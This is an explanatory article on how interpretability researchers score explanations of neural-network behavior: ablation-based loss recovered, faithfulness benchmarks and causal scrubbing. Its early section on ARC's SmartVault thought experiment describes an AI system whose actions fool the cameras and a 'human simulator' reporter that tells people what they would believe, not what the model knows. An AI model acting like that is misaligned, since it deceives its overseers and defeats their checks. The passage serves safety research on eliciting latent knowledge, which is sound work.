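# Measuring how much of a neural network's behavior an explanation accounts for

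## Why explanations of a network need a score

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many numbers that nobody chose by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a network turns inputs into outputs. Its explanations are claims about which internal parts and computations of a network produce a given behavior. Some explanations account for nearly all of the behavior and some for very little, and researchers have devised several measures to tell them apart.

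These numbers are the network's weights. An input arrives as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, for example replacing it with zero if it is negative. A neuron with weights 2 and −4 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 computes 6 − 4 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 1, it computes −2 and passes on 0. The values that neurons pass on are called activations. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, so only the activations change.

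Developers find the weights by training. They start with random weights, run the network on examples, and compute a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the task. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this cycle many times. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss measures how surprising the correct answer was. It equals $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that answer. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A network that gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on that word. At a probability of 1/8 the loss is 3 bits, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

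"Behavior" needs a narrower sense than its everyday one before anyone can say how much of it an explanation covers. Here it means the average of some chosen function $f$ of the output of a network $M$ over a chosen set of inputs $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(M(x))]$$

Behaviors in this sense include a network's average loss on a collection of web pages and the share of addition problems it gets right.

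### Explaining from the weights

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares interpretability researchers to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Anyone who has a network's weights can read each one exactly, record or change any activation, and rerun the experiment with perfect reproducibility, but researchers don't understand how the parts add up to the network's performance. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) illustrates this gap with a prediction that nobody can make. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a high share of randomly generated math problems of a simple kind, but nobody can derive that share from how the model works. The only way to learn it is to run the model and count the correct answers.

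We can always explain why the network gets the problems right by saying that its developers trained it to. Paul Christiano calls this the "teleological" explanation in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The "mechanistic" explanation leaves out the training history. It uses only the weights and properties of the inputs to explain why this particular computation, run on this distribution of inputs, gives this pattern of outputs.

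An explanation of a network's behavior can leave out its training history, because two networks with identical weights give identical outputs on every input, however they were produced. Knowing what a network was trained to do also isn't enough to determine the method it uses. For example, a network trained to add any two numbers from 0 to 99 might store all 10,000 sums, or it might add digit by digit and carry the one. Only a mechanistic explanation helps predict what the network will do with a three-digit number, because that depends on which method it uses.

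### The diamond in the vault

ARC's interest in explanations grew out of a thought experiment in which the difference between two mechanisms matters a great deal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the system carries them out. People judge which predicted videos look good. The system searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video people would judge best.

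Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some end with a diamond on camera because the diamond is still on its pedestal, others because a thief has swapped in a fake or someone has tampered with the camera. The predicted videos can match pixel for pixel, so the people judging them will rate them alike. More cameras would help for a while, but the search would then favor plans that fool all of them at once.

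The predictor still got the video right, which it could hardly have done with a doctored camera unless something in its computation reflected the doctoring. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting that information out eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The goal is to train the model to report the information it has about events that the sensors miss. The obvious method is to add a second output, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, in which people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on hard ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives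 the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only where the person would be wrong, and the training data doesn't include those cases because nobody can label them.

The general aim is a model that never gives an answer it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another. This depends heavily on what "knows" means, and Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition of knowledge. Instead, they list informal signs for judging whether a proposed method has failed. The most mechanical sign is that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking helps lower the model's loss. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, an activation might correlate with tampering by accident without contributing to the prediction.

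### Knowledge as what an explanation has to use

A model knows a fact if a good enough explanation of its predictions has to use that fact. We call this the explanation-based criterion of knowledge.

In the vault, the explanation has to account for a very specific pattern, in which millions of predicted pixels form a diamond that looks consistent from several camera angles and from frame to frame. On ordinary footage, a predictor that models physics in detail produces this pattern because it represents a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way at each moment. Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames. The predicted pixels do not change, but the earlier explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The image stays constant because the robber studied the original and built something to match it. An explanation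 that omits the robber has to treat the match as a huge coincidence, so by the criterion the model knows about the robber.

Several texts come close to stating this. The 2021 report has an appendix on examining the "reasons" for a reporter's consistency. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven, and both kinds of reporter would give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers would fit because the predictor has internal structure that links the two moments, while the human simulator's would fit because it searches for a consistent story. If someone could trace which of these produced the answers, they could tell the two reporters apart. Christiano and colleagues called the idea vague but also said it was probably the approach that excited them most. By the time of the 2022 post, it had become almost all of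 ARC's approach to the problem, in the form of a test. The test is to find the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera in trustworthy footage, then check whether each new prediction came about for that reason.

The closest thing to an outright definition of "the predictor knows P" comes from an objection by Ramana Kumar in the comments under Christiano's post on the AI Alignment Forum. Kumar took the post to define the phrase as the existence of a mechanistic explanation of the outputs that starts from P. He complained that the approach could not fail, because a counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its prediction still holds, and this definition rules out such a case.

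Christiano rejected the charge. Instead of a definition, he offered the weaker claim that if every small explanation of the model's behavior on the training data also applies to the current input, then the model does not know that something odd is going on. This claim could be refuted by a case where people would confidently say that a model distinguishes two mechanisms although no explanation of the relevant kind separates them. He described the word "know" as "an intuitive waypoint that we can skip" if it causes trouble. So none of these sources adopts the criterion as a definition, and the only person who states something like it does so to criticize it.

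Kumar's wording also differs from the criterion in requiring only that some explanation starting from P exist. Explanations are easy to produce, and P can be added as a premise to one that was complete without it. Christiano's reply covers every small explanation, so it is closer to the "has to" in the criterion, and the word "small" already limits an explanation's size.

The explanation must also be specific enough to tell the two cases apart. ARC's second post on the subject, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), gives a deliberately oversimplified example, with a human face in place of the diamond. Suppose a single neuron represented the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. If an explanation of why the model predicts a face relied on this neuron, it would cover the cases where a person was there and fail on those where someone had held up a photograph.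 ARC does not expect real networks to be this simple. It also allows that there may be no efficient way to tell good actions from tampering, even by learning from perfect labels. In that case, ARC concedes, there is a deep sense in which the model does not know that it is tampering.

### The full trace and the empty explanation

Everything in the criterion now depends on "good enough", and two extreme cases show why intuition cannot supply it.

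The full trace of the computation is one extreme. It lists the input, then every multiplication, sum and activation in order, up to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". It exists for every network and every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. For a behavior, which is an average over many inputs, the equivalent is to run the network on all of them and record the results. The 2021 report calls this sort of reason "just because". It is an accurate account of what happened, but it is useless for most purposes. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a trace of one step of text would contain roughly 175 billion multiplications, and the next input would need a completely new trace. Traces of the adding network would look much the same to a reader whether it had memorized its sums or learned to carry.

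At the other extreme, an explanation that makes no claims takes no space to write down and accounts for nothing. Useful explanations lie between the two extremes. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes a small circuit of logic gates with eight on-off inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 settings of them. The empty explanation takes 0 bits and leaves 256 bits of surprise, one for each setting on which the output might have been FALSE. The same post makes a similar comparison between proofs about a network's accuracy. A proof that checks every possible input gives the exact accuracy but is enormously long, while a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but holds for any network.

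The criterion of knowledge gives absurd results if the standard for a good enough explanation is set at either extreme. If the empty explanation is good enough, no fact is ever needed, so the model knows nothing. If only a perfect explanation is good enough, the trace is the only one sure to qualify. It contains every activation, including any that later layers multiply by zero, so whatever those activations happen to encode would count as knowledge. One could object that a trace is only arithmetic and contains no statement about a diamond, but then the model would again know nothing.

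The cases in between are also hard to judge by eye. A table of all 10,000 sums describes the adding network's outputs perfectly. The table may be about the best explanation available if the network memorized the sums, but if it learned to carry, a much shorter explanation exists and the table leaves out the method the network uses. Experts disagree about real networks too. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two published explanations of the same model, trained on an algorithmic task, that both looked valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Without an agreed standard, researchers have to choose between such explanations mostly by taste.

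A score has to measure how much of the behavior an explanation accounts for. A penalty for length or a limit on computation also has to prevent a full trace of the network's computation from getting the best score. The existing measures are loss recovered under resampling ablation, causal scrubbing, description length, surprise accounting, and the accuracy of estimates made without sampling, and they handle these two requirements differently.

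The first step is to state the behavior to be explained, including the set of inputs, because this choice affects every later step. For example, if tampering occurs in one video out of a million, an explanation of how often diamonds appear can ignore tampering with almost no loss in score. The second step is to score each proposed explanation. The third is to set a threshold, the score at which an explanation is good enough. Christiano's 2022 post includes one such rule, for partial explanations. Only then can researchers determine what the model knows, by checking which facts an explanation needs in order to pass.

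## Loss recovered under ablation

Attributing a behavior to certain parts of a network implies that the other parts don't matter for it. Researchers test this claim by ablation. They overwrite the activations of the other parts and measure how much the network's loss rises. Loss recovered expresses the result as a percentage.

### Computing the score

Before ablating anything, researchers choose the function to average, the inputs to average it over, and a baseline, which is the loss assigned to an explanation that accounts for nothing. Suppose a network classifies photos, half of cats and half of dogs, and gives the correct label a probability of 7/8 on every photo. The function is the loss, and its average over the photos is $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. For the baseline, researchers can shuffle the labels, so that each photo carries the label of a randomly drawn one. Half of the labels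 are now wrong. The network gave each wrong label a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits, so the average loss rises to 1.60 bits.

Now suppose someone proposes that the network goes by the shape of the ears, and lists the neurons that detect ears and pass the result on. Researchers leave those neurons alone and replace all other activations with their values on another photo. If the loss after ablation is 0.50 bits, then

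$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{baseline}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{0.50 - 1.60}{0.19 - 1.60} \approx 78\%$$

An explanation in which no part of the network matters would score 0%, because ablation would replace every activation with one from another photo. The network would then answer for that photo, which has the same effect as shuffling the labels. If every part matters, there is nothing to ablate and the explanation scores 100%. Loss recovered therefore does not penalize a full trace of the computation, and it means little without a second figure for how much of the network the explanation keeps.

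The score can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. If the ablation removes parts that were making the network's predictions worse, the loss might fall to 0.10 bits, for a score of 106%. If it makes the network confidently wrong and the loss rises to 2.00 bits, the score is −28%. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that popularized this version of the score, say the percentage makes arithmetic easier but isn't very meaningful as a fraction. They consider a hypothesis more consistent with the model the closer its score is to 100%. By that standard, an explanation that scores 106% is still incomplete, because it leaves out something that makes the network perform worse. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) follows the same reasoning and reports scores above 100% as overshoot instead of capping them.

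### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation replaces an activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the activation's average over the inputs, and resampling ablation uses its value on another, randomly drawn input. If a neuron's activations on four inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 8, mean ablation always sets it to 2, a value it doesn't take on any of those inputs. Resampling ablation sets it to 0 three times out of four and to 8 otherwise.

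The Redwood researchers prefer resampling, partly because zero and mean ablation can give the network activations that never occurred in training. For example, if two neurons' activations form a ring when plotted against each other, the mean lies in the empty middle, and zero may too. Training didn't optimize how later layers respond to such a point, so the ablated network may do better or worse than it should.

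Unlike resampling, mean ablation can distort the measured loss in either direction. Suppose a network that predicts house prices produces higher estimates when a certain module's output is set to its mean, even though the module is irrelevant for the houses being tested. Mean ablation then increases the error if the network's estimates for these houses are usually too high, which makes the module look important, and reduces the error if they are usually too low, which makes the module look harmful.

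*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem with zero ablation in a real language model. The paper compares a proposed set of attention heads, the units that move information between words, with several control sets. For several languages, a control set labeled "Near-zero" kept the most accuracy when researchers zeroed all other heads. But zeroing the control heads did much less damage than zeroing the proposed ones. One explanation in the paper is that zeroing everything else removed heads that interfered with the answer.

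Zero and mean ablation also remove variation that the network may rely on. Redwood illustrates this with a toy case, which its researchers admit is somewhat unrealistic. A network with three modules is trained with dropout, which switches off random parts during training. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but when dropout switches off module 2, it uses module 3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose someone claims that module 2 is irrelevant. Zero ablation has the same effect as dropout, so module 3 takes over, the loss barely changes and the false claim passes. Mean ablation does the same if the module's mean is zero. Under resampling, module 2 stays active but carries information about the wrong input. The network still uses that information, so the loss rises and the claim fails.

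Resampling is also limited because it removes only information that varies between inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One such program outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". To do this, an attention head needs the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Resampling replaces this position information with identical information, so the connection that supplies it looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection look essential.

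Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and the choice between them depends on whether working out the position is part of the behavior. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the connections needed under zero ablation, and the methods seemed to miss part of the mechanism. However, all three methods searched with some form of resampling. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of them to search over connections, then compared all three with the connections needed under resampling. All three recovered the mechanism perfectly.

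### The baseline

The choice of baseline can affect the score as much as the explanation does. In the cat and dog example, the ablated loss is 0.50 bits for every baseline. The last row assumes that zeroing every activation makes the network confidently wrong on many photos.

| Baseline | Baseline loss (bits) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each answer | 1.00 | 62% |
| Shuffled labels | 1.60 | 78% |
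| All activations set to zero | 5.00 | 94% |

Shuffling the labels gives a higher loss than assigning every label equal probability, because the network remains confident even though its predictions are unrelated to the shuffled labels. The Redwood researchers chose this baseline because they want to explain why the network makes its predictions, and someone with no idea why could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs.

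Another baseline is the entire network ablated by the same method as the test. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) set every activation to its mean, which they describe as giving the performance of a model that has information about the task but not about the specific input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same baseline. With this baseline, or with shuffled labels under resampling, an explanation that keeps nothing scores exactly 0%. Some papers still use zero ablation as the baseline. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, a score of 0 means no better than setting a layer's activations to zero, and a negative score means worse. If the baseline performs very badly, almost any explanation looks good, because even a badly damaged network does better.

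### Matching the average or matching each output

Loss recovered compares average losses, so an explanation can score 100% even if the ablated network gives different answers from the original on most inputs. One reader of Redwood's work raised this objection with a toy example. A network has learned $y = \sin x$ almost perfectly, but it is scored by squared error on inputs for which the correct answer is always 0. An explanation whose ablated network computes $\cos x$ would recover 100% of the loss, since $\sin^2 x$ and $\cos^2 x$ both average 1/2 over a full cycle. The reader proposed also comparing the ablated network's output with the original output on each input, and favoring explanations that do well on both measures.

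The Redwood researchers replied that the example averages the wrong function for explaining why the network tracks the sine curve. When the network is scored against zero, an explanation only has to account for how badly $\sin x$ predicts zero, and $\cos x$ predicts it equally badly. If the function averaged were the distance from $\sin x$ instead, the cosine explanation would fail. The reader answered that in a realistic case nobody knows in advance that the network computes a sine, so nobody could choose that function.

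Matching every output generally means explaining noise too. A network with random weights does nothing interesting, but its outputs follow from its weights, and an explanation would have to reproduce them all. Output matching also misses parts that cancel out. If two parts of a network each compute $\sin x$ and a third computes $-\sin x$, an explanation that mentions only one of the first two matches every output exactly but leaves out two thirds of the mechanism. The Redwood researchers conceded that output matching would let through fewer false explanations. They advised trying several measures and being suspicious of an explanation that does well on one and badly on all the others.

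The disagreement is largely about which behavior to explain. Output matching fits the same scheme if the chosen function is the distance between the ablated network's output and the original output. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures explanations this way. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses a coarser measure, counting how often the ablated model picks the same answer as the original, including wrong answers. If a model answers that 7 + 5 is 13, an explanation gets credit for reproducing the 13 and none for correcting it, whereas the average loss would reward the correction. The output-based measures seem safer for finding out what a model has learned, because an explanation that performs well for different reasons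 than the model does is no use for that purpose.

### How much the scores depend on the method

Most of the evidence about ablation scores comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, or of the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and call the resulting score faithfulness. A common formula is loss recovered with another measure $m$ in place of the loss:

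$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The measure $m$ is often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a wrong answer.

The best-studied circuit handles sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found it by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They used the plain ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's, which amounts to a baseline of zero. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes in method:

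- Ablating connections instead of whole parts raised the score substantially. Ablating a part changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole parts.
- Ablating at every word position lowered the score. Wang and colleagues had spared the positions at which their circuit uses each part.
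- Using more sentences to compute the mean raised the score.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with connections at specific word positions, had a median score well over 100%. There was also no standard method to follow, since Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same one.

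The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent and concluded that the circuit fails on many individual examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of this kind of failure to the formula and recommends averaging first. When the model's logit difference is close to zero, so is the denominator, and even a small logit difference in the circuit becomes a huge percentage. This explains the extreme scores, but Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread in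 the middle half of the sentences, which a few tiny denominators would not produce.

Scores in newer models are also sensitive to the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that a behavior depends on fewer connections, and tests the resulting circuits with activations from an altered prompt. With mean ablation instead, a 512-connection circuit in one Llama model scored 0.92 on a task about documenting Python code, while one of the same size in a larger Llama model scored 0.00. The researchers suggest that sensitivity grows with the share of connections ablated. If so, the choice of method affects scores most for small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand.

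Some conclusions depend less on the ablation method than the scores do. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation on six tasks and five models, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing a random set of parts of the same size and type. However, when a circuit consisted of whole attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them, removing it hurt performance on its own task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. With one of their two search methods, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. A circuit can therefore matter a great deal for a task without revealing much about how the model does that task in particular.

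Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits incorrectly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits known circuits to produce variants of equal size, then checks whether the variant with the higher score also does better on new inputs. On one task, the worse variant scored higher in 4.5% of pairs under resampling, 9.9% under mean ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation. This fits Redwood's preference for resampling, though the result comes from a single task.

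Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, object to the way researchers use such scores. A score measures the effect of an intervention on the network. Concluding that a particular mechanism produced the behavior requires further assumptions, such as that ablation doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. Lin and Liu audited ten papers, which they chose by hand. None had a section on these assumptions, and five treated a score as causal evidence without stating the assumptions separately. Because the papers were hand-picked, the counts don't show how common the practice is. The objection doesn't depend on the counts, and Redwood's backup module is an example of the problem.

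### Attempts to standardize the test

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to remove some of this freedom with *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that search for circuits. Each input has a fixed partner whose activations replace the ablated ones. For a multiple-choice question, the partner might list the same answers in a different order, so that the correct letter changes. All methods are tested with the same partners and the same measure, the logit difference.

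Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers were using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the parts that help a model do well, while others wanted every part that affects its answers, including harmful ones. The benchmark has a separate score for each:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rises with faithfulness, with no upper limit. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from the full model in either direction, and 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 improves the CPR but adds 0.2 to the distance. The benchmark tests ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and estimates the areas from those. Keeping the whole network always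 gives a perfect score, but because the measures average over sizes, a method does well only if its small circuits are faithful too.

Using one fixed ablation method for testing makes scores comparable, but it can favor searches that ablate in a similar way. On the GPT-2 version of the "John and Mary" task, one search method had a distance of 0.03 when it used partner inputs to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Random circuits had a distance of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the benchmark ablates with partner inputs. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check how well each search ranked the true connections above the others, with 1 being a perfect score. On that model, the same search method did slightly better with mean ablation (0.78) than with partner inputs (0.73). Part of the large advantage of partner inputs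 on GPT-2 may therefore come from searching and testing in the same way.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several scores side by side. It keeps negative values, and it returns "invalid" instead of a number when the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. One score replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from an altered input, and another removes them. A robustness score repeats the test with other alterations. Paraphrasing the input, for example, should leave the result unchanged. Researchers still have to decide which score to trust, but they can see when a good result depends on a single choice.

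### Loss gaps as training compute

A model can lose much of its ability even when the score is close to 100%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found an example in OpenAI's GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognize. The sum only approximates the activations, so researchers measure how much is lost by putting it in their place and running the rest of the model.

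With a dictionary of 16 million entries, Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss against a zero-ablation baseline. They considered this figure misleading because zeroing the activations causes such a high loss that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. They instead reported how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

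Both figures describe the same loss. They differ so much because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last small reduction takes most of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show this with newer measurements in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into about 10,000 simple pieces and estimated which pieces matter at each word. They then ran the model with different selections of pieces and looked up when the original model had reached the same loss during training.

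The table shows their losses in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The third column converts these losses into loss recovered. The baseline assigns equal probability to each of the 50,277 tokens (words or parts of words) in the model's vocabulary, which gives a loss of 10.83 nats.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
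| All pieces | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, and the remaining 92% lowered it by only 0.31. An explanation that recovers 96% of the loss could therefore leave out much of what the model learned after that point, but the increase in loss could also come from small errors spread over every prediction. Training compute conveys the size of the gap better than a percentage of loss does, but it doesn't identify what the explanation leaves out.

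Bushnaq and colleagues note that their 8 to 27% covers a whole model, while Gao and colleagues reached 10% after replacing a single layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models made similarly efficient use of their training, which may not be true. The models also differ enormously in size. The 26.9% also depends on turning pieces down at random. When an optimizer chose the amounts to maximize damage, the KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 25.3 after 160. Random ablation is clearly the milder test, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation should have to survive every such attack.

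A loss restated as training compute still needs a baseline. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports an attempt to replace part of a language model with written explanations. The researchers described one layer's dictionary entries in English, had another model predict from the descriptions how active each entry would be, and fed the predictions back into the network. When they replaced every entry, the loss matched that of the same model after 10 to 15% of its training. Setting the layer's output to zero, which requires no explanation, gave a similar loss.

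## Causal scrubbing, step by step

An ablation score shows that certain neurons matter for a behavior, but not what they compute. In the cat and dog example, the test left the supposed ear neurons alone, so the score would be the same if they detected whiskers. Causal scrubbing tests both claims. It replaces the ear neurons' activations too, with their activations on another photo with ears of the same shape. If the neurons respond only to ear shape, this replacement makes no difference.

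Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Researchers had previously designed new checks by hand for each explanation. Chan and colleagues wanted a procedure that would derive the checks automatically from a precisely stated hypothesis.

### The graph, the hypothesis and the tree

Researchers first write the network as a graph. Its nodes are computations, and its arrows show which earlier results each computation uses. The last node usually computes the loss, so each input includes the correct answer. Researchers can split or merge nodes as long as the graph's output still exactly matches the network's on every input in the dataset.

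The hypothesis is a second, smaller graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3. A mapping pairs each of these nodes with a node of the network. If an arrow links two nodes in the small graph, an arrow must also link the corresponding network nodes. The mapping implies only that two inputs with the same value of a feature are interchangeable at the paired network node. It doesn't specify which activation stands for "yes" and which for "no".

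Next, researchers unfold the network's graph into a tree. In the original graph, several later nodes may use the same activation, so replacing it affects all of them. In the tree, every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The tree gives the same output as the network when all the copies are identical, but researchers can change the input on one path without changing it on the others.

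The algorithm then works backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random. It supplies the correct answer.
2. For each node that feeds into the output and appears in the hypothesis, draw a new input with the same value of that node's feature.
3. Move to that node, treat the new input as its reference, and repeat step 2 for the nodes that feed into it. Continue until every path reaches the raw input.
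4. Wherever the hypothesis leaves out a node, use that node's activation on a completely random input.
5. Compute the output from all these activations and record the loss.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs, and researchers usually convert it into loss recovered. In step 4, all omitted nodes that feed into the same node share one random input. Otherwise the score would depend on whether someone drew a layer of eight attention heads as one node or eight.

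### A three-node example

Suppose a network receives the results of two dice and predicts whether at least one of them is above 3. Node A outputs 1 if the first die is above 3 and 0 otherwise. Node B does the same for the second die. Node D outputs 1, meaning yes, if A or B outputs 1. The network is always right, so its loss, the share of wrong answers, is 0.

The correct hypothesis assigns these same features to A, B and D. In one run, the reference roll might be (5, 2), for which the right answer is yes. For D, the algorithm draws another roll for which the answer is yes, say (1, 6). The first die of this roll is not above 3, so A can take its activation from any roll whose first die is 3 or less, such as (2, 5), and outputs 0. The second die is above 3, so B can use (3, 4), and outputs 1. D combines 0 and 1 into a yes, which is correct for the reference roll, even though no part of the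 network processed that roll. D's answer is correct on every run, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

Now suppose someone claims that A detects whether the first die is even. D would then represent "the first die is even or the second is above 3", which is true of three quarters of all rolls. Among those rolls, the correct answer is yes 8/9 of the time. The scrubbed network also outputs yes 8/9 of the time, but independently of the correct answer, because the algorithm has drawn new rolls. The two disagree with probability 2 × 8/9 × 1/9, or 16/81. For the remaining quarter of rolls, each is yes 1/3 of the time and they disagree with probability 4/9. The scrubbed loss is therefore

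$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{16}{81} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{7}{27} \approx 26\%$$

Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 37.5%, so the false hypothesis recovers 31%. Ordinary ablation would give both hypotheses 100%, because both include every node.

### Why the test is demanding

Chan and colleagues proved that causal scrubbing makes the copies of the input as random as the hypothesis allows. The hypothesis requires, at each of its nodes, that the combinations of values arriving there occur as often as they do on ordinary inputs. Many ways of choosing the copies would meet these constraints, and causal scrubbing uses the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The copies therefore have nothing in common except the relationships that the hypothesis lists.

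In the dice example, one roll has an entropy of 5.2 bits. An ordinary run uses the same roll everywhere, so its total entropy is also 5.2 bits. Scrubbing under the correct hypothesis uses a reference roll, a roll for A and a roll for B, with a combined entropy of 14.7 bits. Three unrelated rolls would have 15.5 bits. The 0.8-bit difference comes from the only constraint on the three rolls, which is that the rolls for A and B together must give the same answer as the reference roll.

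Each copy is still a typical input on its own, so every node that takes the input directly receives realistic data. But the replacements remove any relationship between parts of the network that the hypothesis omits, and the loss usually rises if the network relies on that relationship. The algorithm makes all the replacements at once. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that he saw no simpler way to get a single number for a whole explanation.

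One early reader worried that this test is too strict. Shlegeris replied elsewhere that if a network really has the structure someone describes, the replacements shouldn't affect its average output, so he couldn't see how a true hypothesis could fail the test. The exception was middling scores, which he didn't know how to judge. A more practical problem is the amount of computation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

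### Balancing parentheses

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each and classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. They had already studied it by other means and thought they knew its algorithm.

A string is balanced if it passes two tests. Reading from the right, we add 1 for each ")" and subtract 1 for each "(". The total must end at zero (the count test) and never fall below zero (the running-total test). The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the running-total test, because its total starts at −1. According to the hypothesis, a head in the first layer computes the proportion of open parentheses from each position to the end. Two later heads use this proportion for the count test, and a third uses it for the running-total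 test.

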